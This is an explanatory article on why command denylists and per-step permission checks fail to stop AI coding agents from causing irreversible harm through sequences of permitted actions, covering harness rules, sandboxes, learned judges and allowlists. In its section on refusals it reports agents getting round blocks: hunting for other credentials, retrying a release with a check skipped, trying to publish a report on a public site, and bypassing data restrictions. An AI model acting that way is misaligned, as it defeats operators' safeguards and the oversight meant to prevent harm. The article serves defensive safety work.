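# Why lists of dangerous commands do not stop AI agents from causing irreversible harm step by step

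## How is an agent's command checked before it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. The tools let the model run commands on a computer, edit files, query databases and send requests to web services. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, began as programming tools, but people now use them for much other office work.

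An agent that can do useful work on a company's systems can also do irreversible damage, such as erasing a customer database and its backups. Operators often guard against this with a denylist, which is a list of command patterns to refuse. Commands that match no pattern either run or go to another check. A denylist checks one command at a time, by its wording. But irreversible harm is often composed harm, meaning harm from a sequence of actions that would each pass the check alone. The damage depends on how the actions combine and on facts that appear in no command's text, such as whether a second backup exists, who owns the data, or how soon the old copy expires.

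### From request to effect

A language model produces only text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request, a description of the available tools and some facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments.

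In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first outputs a tool call for the shell, the program that runs typed commands, with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model can then output the next call, perhaps an edit. The loop continues until the model outputs a message instead of a tool call, and one turn can contain hundreds of calls.

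A preventive safeguard must act after the model requests a call and before the harness runs it. At that point the harness has the text of the call and may also have the trace, the ordered record of what the agent has done so far in the run. The call has not yet had any effect that the harness could check.

An agent's commands take effect in different places. An edit changes a file on the same machine. A database command goes to a server, which carries out whatever the agent's login permits. A request to send an email or delete a cloud disk goes to an outside service, and whether anyone can undo it depends on that service. Agents reach many outside services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are connector programs that offer the model extra tools.

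### Refuse, ask, allow

The harness usually checks tool calls against three lists of patterns. It blocks calls that match the denylist, runs calls that match the allowlist without further checks, and waits for a person to approve or reject calls that match the ask list. A typical pattern specifies only the first words of a command.

A call can match rules in more than one list. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A more specific rule gets no preference, so a team that denies every command of a cloud provider's tool cannot then allow the single command that lists stored files. Codex uses the same ranking, but according to OpenAI's *Rules*, it collects every matching rule and applies the strictest, with "forbidden" above "prompt" and "prompt" above "allow".

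Agent software from Docker, a company best known for packaging programs into isolated containers, checks rules in a different order. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose a team allows everything a certain program can do but adds one of its riskier functions to the ask list. With the same rules, Claude Code would stop and ask, while Docker's agent would run the command because it checks the allow list before the ask list.

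An agent's software also needs a rule for calls that match no list. Docker's software labels each call safe, destructive or unknown and lets the user choose among four modes. The strictest mode prompts the user before every call, another runs safe calls and prompts for the rest, a third runs safe calls and blocks the rest, and the loosest runs everything. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that it normally runs without prompting. For most other commands, it prompts the user in manual mode and has a model decide in automatic mode.

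The harness enforces these rules, and Anthropic says that a prompt affects what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. The lists are only some of the checks. In Anthropic's kit for developers who build their own agents, a request goes through hooks (small programs that the operator supplies), then deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a function in which the developer's own code can decide whether to allow it.

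A single shell line can hold several commands, so Claude Code and Codex split the line where they can and check each part. If any part is forbidden, they block the whole line. But this only covers commands that arrive together in one call. A Codex rule, for example, consists of a pattern, a decision, an optional reason and some test examples, with no field for commands the agent ran earlier.

### What a sandbox adds

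A list checks the wording of a command, whereas a sandbox limits which files the command can touch and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system enforces these limits. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the difference in two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

In Codex's default mode for local work, the agent can edit files and run routine commands within its project folder, but it must ask before going further. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that these limits also apply to every program a command starts, so a test runner or package installer works inside the same boundary as the agent. This makes a sandbox more robust than a list of commands. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code notes that the sandbox boundary holds regardless of what the command does, while permission rules depend on a check inside Claude Code before the tool runs.

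However, OpenAI states that actions already allowed inside the sandbox run without extra review. If the project folder holds the only copy of a week's work, an agent can delete that copy without leaving the sandbox. Bolin also writes that the sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A production database behind such a tool is therefore outside the sandbox, a gap that matters more for companies than for hobbyists.

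### Four kinds of safeguard

A denylist is fast, uses little compute, gives the same result every time, and can be read by anyone on the team. It catches only the commands its writers foresaw, in roughly the form they expected, and Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a command is not a security boundary around the program.

A policy engine also applies explicit rules, but they can cover a call's arguments, the user behind the call, the data involved and, in some designs, earlier calls. A rule might permit refunds up to a hundred dollars, or forbid outgoing messages once the agent has opened a customer's file. Someone has to write these rules, and the engine needs reliable access to the facts they depend on.

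A learned judge is a model that reads a proposed action with some of its context and decides whether it may run. It can block a dangerous command that nobody foresaw, but its mistakes can be hard to predict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several paid plans would use one meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After the judge refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

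Undo lets the action happen and then repairs the result, through means such as a disk snapshot, a file's version history, or a compensating step like refunding a mistaken charge. It doesn't require predicting which actions will do harm, but it works only if the means of repair survives and somebody notices the harm in time.

Operators combine several of these checks. OpenAI (2026) reports running Codex internally in a sandbox, with rules on command prefixes and a network policy that allows expected addresses, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When a request would cross the sandbox boundary, a second agent receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve it in the user's place. The security team uses logs of prompts, approvals and tool results to work out afterwards what an agent did and why. OpenAI does not mention backups or rollback in this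 account.

### Two ways to be wrong

A check made before a command runs can be wrong in two ways. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 10 of them harmful. The check blocks 8 of the harmful calls and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so its false-negative rate is 2/10, or 20%, and its false-positive rate is 99/990, or 10%. Although the check catches most of the harmful calls, a person reviewing the 107 blocked calls would find that only 8, or about one in thirteen, were harmful.

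A check can avoid all false negatives by refusing everything, or all false positives by permitting everything, so neither rate means much alone. The trade-off gets harder in long runs. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 300 harmless calls is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would lower the figure somewhat. Still, anyone who wants an agent to work through the night has a strong reason to demand very few false positives, and reducing them for a given check usually means letting more harmful actions through.

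Measuring either rate also requires sorting single actions into harmful and harmless. That doesn't work for composed harm, where every call may be harmless by itself but the sequence causes damage. A check with perfect scores on single calls will then still miss the damage.

### How much a person still reads

For a long time, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported that users accepted 97% of prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) points out that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run side by side.

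Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching the agent. They intervened when something looked wrong instead of approving each step in advance, which is a reasonable way to supervise work whose mistakes can be repaired.

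Later figures from OpenAI make it less likely that people closely read what their agents do. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company were each running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over parallel agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher who spent the whole workday watching the agents in real time would see less than a third of what they did.

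In OpenAI's research organisation, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But agents are coming to need less help. In October they finished 35% of tasks of that length without intervention, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

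Anthropic had its model Claude classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, one call at a time. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The company acknowledges that it could not reconstruct from this data how single actions combine into longer sequences, so the 0.8% excludes harm that arises only from the combination.

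## Why can a list of dangerous commands not be completed?

A company that wants to protect a file of customer records might begin its denylist with the operating system's delete command. But a program can also erase the records by saving an empty version over the file. A script that clears out old data can delete the folder that contains the file, and a version-control tool can restore the project to a version from before the file existed. The company wants to prevent a change to its data, but its rule matches only the text of a command, and many different commands can produce the same change.

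The same mismatch causes needless refusals. A rule that blocks any line containing `DROP TABLE`, the database instruction that deletes a table, also blocks a search of the manual for that phrase, even though the search changes nothing.

### One effect, many commands

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) define a rule as a test on a command and its arguments that returns either "blocked" or "not blocked". They define an operation as a function from one state of the computer to another. Deleting a file, for example, takes a state in which the file exists to a state in which it doesn't. A list fully blocks an operation on a given machine only if it matches every combination of command and arguments that performs the operation there.

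Let P(o, h) be the set of commands that perform operation o on machine h, and let B be the set of commands that the list blocks. The list is complete for o on h when P(o, h) ⊆ B. If even one command in P(o, h) is not in B, the agent can still perform the operation.

Whoever writes a denylist controls only which commands it blocks. The commands an agent can run depend on the machine's software, and their number grows whenever someone installs a package. Developers often store a denylist with the project's code, so the same list ends up on laptops and servers with different software. An agent can also add commands during a run by writing new programs and running them.

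Blocking every program that can destroy a file would stop the agent's work, because many of them, such as editors and copying tools, are programs it needs all day. A rule that covers only the first words of a command often can't separate a program's harmless uses from its harmful ones, so whoever writes the list has to either block some harmless uses or allow some harmful ones.

Chen and Lin examined 1,709 real denylists and found that 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists targeting a given operation did not fully block it, depending on the operation. Repairing a list would take, on average, 217 more commands for reading files and 180 for everything the list targeted. The study covered only file operations on one standard Linux system. Chen and Lin ran each command to confirm its effect, so the gaps they found are real, though they may have missed others. However, they assumed an attacker who knows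 the list and controls what the agent proposes. Their figures measure how many lists have a gap, not how often an agent that is merely mistaken would run a command its list fails to block.

### Programs that run other programs

Some programs make the list harder to complete because what they do is not fixed. Build tools and task schedulers start other programs, and an interpreter, such as Python's, carries out whatever instructions it receives. To judge a call to an interpreter, a checker has to work out what those instructions will do.

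No checker can get this right for every program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that this limit applies to any yes-or-no question about what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. The only exceptions are questions that have the same answer for all programs.

No checker can correctly determine, for every script, whether running it would delete the customer file. To see why, take any program that only calculates and never touches a file, and write a script that runs this program and then deletes the customer file. The script deletes the file if and only if the program finishes, so a checker that worked for every script could also determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

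This theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. On a real machine, the question can be answered in principle, though finding the answer could take longer than anyone can wait. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that approves only the scripts it can prove harmless. Such a checker would never let a harmful script through, but it would refuse many harmless ones, which would often obstruct a programming agent because it constantly runs new code.

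Denylists also face a more ordinary obstacle, which probably matters more in practice. The text of a call often doesn't contain the program that will run, so even an excellent analysis of that text can't reveal the call's effect. For example, a call may name only an interpreter and a script, and the script's contents may have changed since somebody last read it. The script may also take its instructions from a settings file or a website.

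One response is to give the check more information. Anthropic instructs its learned judge to assess an action by its real-world impact instead of its wording, and to read any script the agent wrote earlier before letting the agent run it. A sandbox doesn't have to predict what a program will do, but it still has to allow the access the work requires.

### Permit by default or refuse by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, describes the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which it credits to an earlier suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A denylist with no further check behind it does the opposite, because it allows anything its rules don't refuse.

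Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a forgotten permission is easier to notice than a forgotten exclusion. Someone who lacks a permission can't do their work, so they complain and get it the same day. When an exclusion is missing, the access succeeds, so nobody has a reason to complain and the gap may go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, a missing entry in an agent's allowlist interrupts its work, while a missing entry in its denylist has no symptom until the agent does the damage.

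Sudo, a program on Unix-like systems that lets chosen users run commands with an administrator's powers, has a similar problem. A file called sudoers sets out who may run what. An administrator can write a rule that permits every command except a few dangerous ones, just as a denylist does for an agent with an otherwise open shell. The sudoers manual warns that excluding commands this way is generally not effective, because a user can easily get round it, and that such restrictions are advisory at best.

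In a 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the security engineer Marcus Ranum put "default permit" first and "enumerating badness" second. He compared the roughly 75,000 viruses that an antivirus program had to recognise with the 30 or so legitimate programs installed on his own computer. Keeping track of the 30 programs was less work, and their number didn't grow whenever someone wrote a new virus.

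Ranum's comparison applies only partly to agents, because his 30 programs were a stable set, whereas a programming agent may at any time need a tool that nobody on the team has used before. Saltzer and Schroeder also asked that protection be easy to use, so that people would apply it routinely. Protection that stops an agent at every unfamiliar command is not easy to use, and people respond by switching it off.

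Most agent software therefore takes a middle course and sends unlisted commands to a person or to a model trained to judge them. In principle, asking a person amounts to refusal by default, since nothing runs until somebody agrees. But Claude Code's users approve nearly every request. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to run a single action. A dangerous command missing from the denylist will thus usually reach a person who is in the habit of approving requests.

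### What an agent does after a refusal

When a harness blocks a call, the model normally receives the refusal as a tool result and produces another call. Developers train agents to finish tasks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that this training creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

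After a denylist blocks a command, it can't detect whether the agent's next call respects the purpose of the rule or defeats it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the harness blocks the agent's attempt to delete a folder of old logs. The agent could respect the rule's purpose by compressing the logs or asking the user which ones matter, or it could defeat that purpose by deleting the same folder with another program.

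Trębacz and colleagues report that after their learned judge refuses an action, Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge. The judge refused seven. In four of those cases the agent continued by a safer path, and in three it stopped and asked the user. These refusals came with a reason, though, which the agent could use to plan its next step. A bare message that a command is forbidden gives the agent much less information. OpenAI also watches for attempts to game the judge and stops a run after repeated refusals.

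Other cases went worse, at least until a second check intervened. In one from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other credentials. In another, a preliminary check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with the check skipped. In a third session Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before Anthropic's judge blocked the attempt. No rule had refused anything in this last case. The agent responded to an ordinary failure by looking for another route, which would have been much more harmful.

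An agent that keeps trying can get past a guard that blocks most routes to a forbidden effect. Suppose there are 20 such routes and the guard blocks each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, the guard would have to block each route with a probability of about 99.7%.

The 64% figure assumes that gaps in the list are independent, which is probably false. An author who forgets one way of erasing a disk is likely to forget similar ones, and one who has studied disk tools will cover many at once. If the gaps cluster so that the guard blocks either all 20 routes or none, the chance of an open route falls to 5%. The real figure is probably between 5% and 64%. The agent also has to find an open route, which is harder when refusals are limited. If the harness hands control back to a person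 after three refusals in a row, and the agent tries independent routes one at a time, its chance of getting through first is 1 − 0.95³, about 14%.

Agents have also worked around restrictions on systems that belonged to other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. In two of them, Claude got around a restriction on data or a limit in one of its tools. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests. That closes every route through the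 web, including routes nobody had thought of, but most companies can't do the same to an agent whose job requires the web.

The cases Anthropic disclosed show that a capable model sometimes continues past a restriction without an attacker telling it to. They can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because Anthropic did not say how many times Claude stopped at a restriction.

Microsoft has proposed to address this with rules for how its models behave. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that a draft code bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and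 planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

If models followed such a rule reliably, gaps in a denylist would matter less, because an agent would stop at the first refusal instead of searching for a command the list omits. But the rule needs some interpretation. If the harness forbids an agent to delete old logs and the agent compresses them instead, most users would be glad. Whether the agent has "worked around" the block depends on what the block was for. Anthropic includes a message with each refusal by its judge, instructing the agent to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. The operator of a denylist can give similar guidance by stating the purpose of each rule, for example that nobody may remove anything from this folder without asking the finance team. The agent can then apply that purpose to commands the list omits, though the harness does not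 force it to.

### What lists do well

A denylist is still useful. It is easy to set up and run, and it blocks or allows a command regardless of what the agent has written to justify it. A team can review a new rule like any other code change, and after an accident it can check which rules were in force and whether any matched.

Learned judges lack the determinism of fixed rules. Trębacz and colleagues concede that their judge "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic still has Claude Code apply most of a user's permission rules before the judge considers a command. If a company never wants an action taken, a fixed rule that blocks only its obvious form is still worth having alongside a judge that might be persuaded to allow it.

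Lists are also better against accidents than against attackers. An attacker searches for commands the list omits, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will usually try the ordinary command for the job, which is the one the list's author thought of first. If agents attempt 100 mistaken deletions and 90 of them use one of three common commands, a list of those three stops 90 of the first attempts, even if dozens of rarer commands could have done the same damage. Chen and Lin counted how many commands a list omits, which gives each omission the same weight however often agents use the command. A list written after a known accident can therefore be a good defence against a repeat, provided that the agent stops or chooses a safer path when the list blocks a command.

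Whether the list can be completed also depends on how much the agent can run. An agent with a shell can combine hundreds of programs and write new ones, so its list can't be completed. A customer service agent may have no shell, only a dozen functions such as looking up an order, sending a message and issuing a refund. Its operator can work out what each function changes and deny the ones that move money. That list can be complete, at least for harm done by a single call, until someone adds another function or connects an existing one to a more powerful service.

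This suggests that a denylist is useful as one check among several, if it is limited to a few commands that have no good use in the setting at hand. It becomes a problem when a team treats a command's not matching the list as evidence that the command is safe.

### Allowlists and their broad entries

Unlike a list of dangerous commands, an allowlist refuses anything not on it, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised. Listing what the agent needs takes less work than listing everything that could go wrong, and an omission shows up as a blocked task. The agent can't run a new program on the machine until somebody adds it to the list.

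How well an allowlist protects depends on how much each entry permits. An entry for a code formatter permits little, but an entry for an interpreter lets the agent run arbitrary instructions, so the allowlist no longer limits what it can do. A person who has approved the same interpreter forty times in a morning has an obvious motive to add that entry.

Anthropic reported in August that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It said 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which are essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly half of all active users had an entry that undoes the allowlist, and in the second, about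 a quarter did. The company also reported growth of roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Some users turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of staff allowed every command that begins with the name of the Python interpreter. These staff work at a company that builds agents, and many of them presumably know what an interpreter can do, so more training about the risk would probably not change their behaviour much while the prompts keep coming.

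Claude Code's automatic mode suspends the broadest of these allowlist entries so that its learned judge checks the commands they would have let through. It restores the entries when the user switches to another mode. This requires a list of entries that are too broad, and Anthropic acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The list is in effect a denylist of allow-rules, and it has the same weakness as other denylists. It is still an improvement, because it removes the entries that people write most often.

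Narrower allowlist entries reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. InfoQ (2026) describes a case in which an approved network destination still let an agent's files reach an outsider. The destination was a legitimate service, but it could do more than the person who approved it had in mind. Even entries that permit exactly what was intended can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that answers complaints can reasonably be allowed to read customer records, and permission to post in a channel that outside contractors can see is also reasonable on its own. An agent with both permissions can leak the records without making any call that the allowlist should have refused.

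## How do permitted steps add up to irreversible harm?

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the cost of storing a database. The database system regularly saves a snapshot, or copy, of the data and deletes each snapshot after 30 days. The agent shortens this period to 1 day to save space. It then finds a column that no program appears to use and deletes it and its data. Three days later, someone in finance runs a report that needs the column.

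A technician could have copied the column back from a snapshot under the old retention period, but the new one is shorter, and the last snapshot that contained the column expired two days ago. The operator had permitted both steps, and each was reasonable to permit.

Microsoft's *Data retention in Fabric Data Warehouse (Preview)* describes a real setting of this kind. The product, a database for analysis, keeps 30 days of history by default. Customers can choose any period from 1 to 120 days, and a shorter one costs less to store. Microsoft warns that data lost by shortening the period stays lost even if the customer soon lengthens it again. It gives a similar warning about backups in Azure SQL Database, but its tips for using less backup storage with one version of that product include cutting retention to the minimum the customer needs. An agent that shortened backup retention there to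 save money would be following Microsoft's advice.

### When the loss becomes final

Let R(t) be the retention period in force t days after the drop. Assume that the system saved a snapshot just before the drop and deletes it once its age reaches the retention period. If someone notices the loss after D days, the column can be restored only if R(t) > t at every moment from the drop until then. If nobody changes the retention period after the drop, it has to be longer than D days.

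| What happens | Loss noticed | Can the column be restored? |
|---|---|---|
| Retention stays at 30 days, agent drops column | Day 3 | Yes |
| Agent cuts retention to 1 day, then drops column | Day 3 | No |
| Agent cuts retention to 1 day, then drops column | After 12 hours | Yes |
| Agent cuts retention to 7 days, then drops column | Day 3 | Yes |
| Agent drops column, then cuts retention to 1 day an hour later | Day 3 | No |
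| Retention stays at 30 days, agent drops column | Day 45 | No |
| Agent cuts retention to 1 day and drops column, someone restores the 30-day setting after 12 hours | Day 3 | Yes |
| Agent cuts retention to 1 day and drops column, someone restores the 30-day setting on day 2 | Day 3 | No |

Swapping the two steps makes no difference here, because the snapshot still expires before anyone looks for it. Restoring the 30-day setting helps only while the snapshot still exists. Microsoft says that in its warehouse, data still inside the shorter window when the window is lengthened stays available for the longer period.

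The delay before anyone notices a mistake is hard to predict and tends to be longest in the cases an agent is most likely to get wrong. For example, a column may look unused because a program reads it only at the end of each quarter. If an agent deleted that column, nobody would miss it for weeks, perhaps not until after even the 30-day period had run out.

The outcome also depends on the vendor. An agent could take the same two steps on two databases and cause a few days' inconvenience on one and permanent data loss on the other. Snowflake's *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* describes a seven-day period, after the customer's own retention period ends, in which the company may be able to recover old data. With a 1-day retention period, a loss noticed on day 3 might therefore still be repairable. Snowflake offers this recovery only on a best-effort basis, it can take several days, and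 it doesn't work for tables that contain data loaded through one of the company's older streaming systems.

### Why perfect classification would not prevent it

A trace of actions a₁, …, aₙ does composed harm if the check permits each aᵢ by itself but the trace as a whole causes harm. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives a similar definition, except that the check can also use each action's immediate context. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines a related failure, in which every action passes its local check but the trace as a whole violates what the user authorised.

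Even a check that classifies every command correctly can let an agent destroy data. Such a check would record whether each command, run alone with the system in its usual state, would do lasting harm. Shortening the retention period would do no lasting harm, because the current data remains intact. Neither would dropping the column, because it could be restored for 30 days. The check therefore correctly permits both commands, and the agent destroys the data by running one after the other.

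The operator could classify one of the two commands as harmful, but a check that receives only the command gives the same answer every time, so it would also refuse that command in every run where it does no damage. Such a check must either permit the harmful run or refuse some harmless ones, however well the commands are classified.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two runs of an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct live traffic to the selected version, but it must not expose customers to unreviewed code. In the safe run it takes all three steps in that order, and in the unsafe run it skips the review. The last action is identical in both, so a check that keeps no record of earlier actions must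 either permit both runs or block both.

A better check for the storage example might look up the retention period before permitting a drop. That would catch the original order of events, but the check would then depend on a fact about the system as well as the command. To catch the reverse order, it would also need to look for recent drops before permitting a shorter retention period.

### The forms composed harm takes

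The storage example is one of many in which an agent removes a safeguard before taking a risky step. Similarly, an agent moving files to cheaper storage can lose them if it deletes the originals after a failed copy. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research showing that individually safe tool calls can cause harm in sequence when no step checks whether the previous one succeeded. The paper adds that an early irreversible action limits which later mistakes anyone can correct.

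Harm can also accumulate from small amounts. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of three purchases that are each within the rules but together exceed a daily spending limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives a worked example of fifty agents that each manage one product line and may place supplier orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day, but checks on individual orders let the total reach $600,000. The agents need not coordinate, since a single price alert could prompt many of them to order at once.

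Disclosures of information can add up in the same way. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent's total disclosure exceeded that limit, although every action passed its own check. With an added guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs, which is no clear improvement. A second model never exceeded it in 60 runs. Both models were subject to the same weakness in the check, so how often that weakness leads to harm evidently also depends on the agent.

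Another common combination is reading private data and later sending information out. The complaints agent could do this because it has access to both customer records and a contractors' channel. Unlike a deletion, which can often be reversed from a backup, the disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read the data.

Even a person who approves each step can miss the harm the steps add up to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. In the study, 80 volunteers reviewed requests, most of which were either entirely legitimate or, like this one, unsafe only because of earlier steps. Reviewers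 who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Others also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log. The extra information appears to have helped, but these reviewers still approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16.

Dhodapkar and Pishori measured how often such combinations arise without an attacker. They ran an agent 357 times across 40 simulated tasks. They counted a violation of their rules in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. The figure for research and communication is probably too high, because they built the tasks to contain opportunities for harm and based their labels on which tools and files the agent used, so even a carefully anonymised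 email could count as a leak. The large difference between the groups still fits the idea that the risk is greatest where an agent both handles sensitive data and communicates with others. Most of their rules concern sensitive data, so the low figure for system administration is weak evidence about cases like the storage example.

An agent can also do harm by using authority granted for another purpose. Suppose a company lets an agent delete customer records to handle erasure requests. Later, someone asks the agent to speed up a slow report, and it deletes thousands of old records that the report has to search. Each deletion is allowed because the permission check doesn't consider why the permission was granted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes failures of this kind to access control that evaluates each request alone, under a policy that stays fixed for the whole session.

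Sometimes an earlier step changes what a later name refers to. A team may keep two copies of a database, called "live" and "test", and swap the names during an upgrade. If an agent swaps the names and then runs its usual command to empty "test", it erases the data customers were using before the swap, even though the command's text is the same as always. The change can also come from outside. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that check a file or web page, then act on what they found even though it has since changed. It reports that *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested agents for this flaw on 66 tasks, and that three countermeasures together reduced the flaw's rate from 12% of runs to 8%.

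Finally, the steps may be split between agents or sessions. The finance department's agent could shorten the retention period on Monday, and a developer's agent could drop the column on Tuesday. Neither agent would have behaved oddly, and neither trace would contain both steps. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) makes the same observation about data that one agent reads and another later writes into a different application. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) shows that a shared file is enough to connect two agents, with an example in which one reads private data and saves a file, and another with network access then opens it. Restricting each agent separately doesn't solve this, because the two can do more together than either can alone.

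### Too many sequences to list

An operator who extended the denylist from single commands to sequences of commands would have too many sequences to review. An agent with 40 permitted actions has 40⁵, or 102.4 million, possible sequences of length five. A person reviewing one every second without stopping would need more than three years. There are about 10 quadrillion sequences of length ten, and an agent can take many more than ten actions in a single turn. These counts also ignore arguments, although most actions can take many different ones.

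Most of these sequences are harmless, but there are still far too many harmful ones for anyone to write down and maintain. Pandey and colleagues had a program find every violating sequence in a small model with 11 actions. It found one of length three and 29,337 of length seven, or about one in 660 of the possible sequences of that length.

Listing pairs is more manageable. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, used software to check all 992 ordered pairs in a catalogue of 32 tools. *Mind the Gap* describes using a language model to label every ordered pair of an agent's tools by whether the second could act on something that had changed since the first checked it. But some conflicts appear only when three tools are combined. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one tool may run in network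 zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two share a zone, but no zone permits all three. The 32-tool catalogue has 4,960 sets of three, even if order is ignored. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result for agents that pool their abilities. Two agents that could never reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together when the goal requires several abilities at once, and a model that records only links between pairs can't represent this.

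A rule can cover many sequences without listing them. In the 40-action case, 1,186,770 five-action sequences include both shortening the retention period and dropping a column. One rule could stop them all by refusing whichever of the two actions comes second. But it would have to track earlier actions, which a list of command patterns doesn't do. It would also refuse some harmless runs, such as one where the agent restores the retention period to 30 days before dropping the column.

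### Is one step always to blame?

Many engineers would say that the mistake in the storage example was dropping the column, which the agent wrongly concluded nobody used. If nobody had used it, the short retention period would have done no harm. On this view, composed harm is ordinary harm caused by a misclassified step, and the remedy is to classify that step correctly.

The agent made a mistake about the column, but the company could have repaired that mistake alone in an afternoon. The permanent loss required both steps. When small amounts add up, there may be no mistaken step at all. If three purchases of $40 exceed a daily limit of $100, cancelling any one of them brings the total back under the limit, so none can be singled out as the one at fault.

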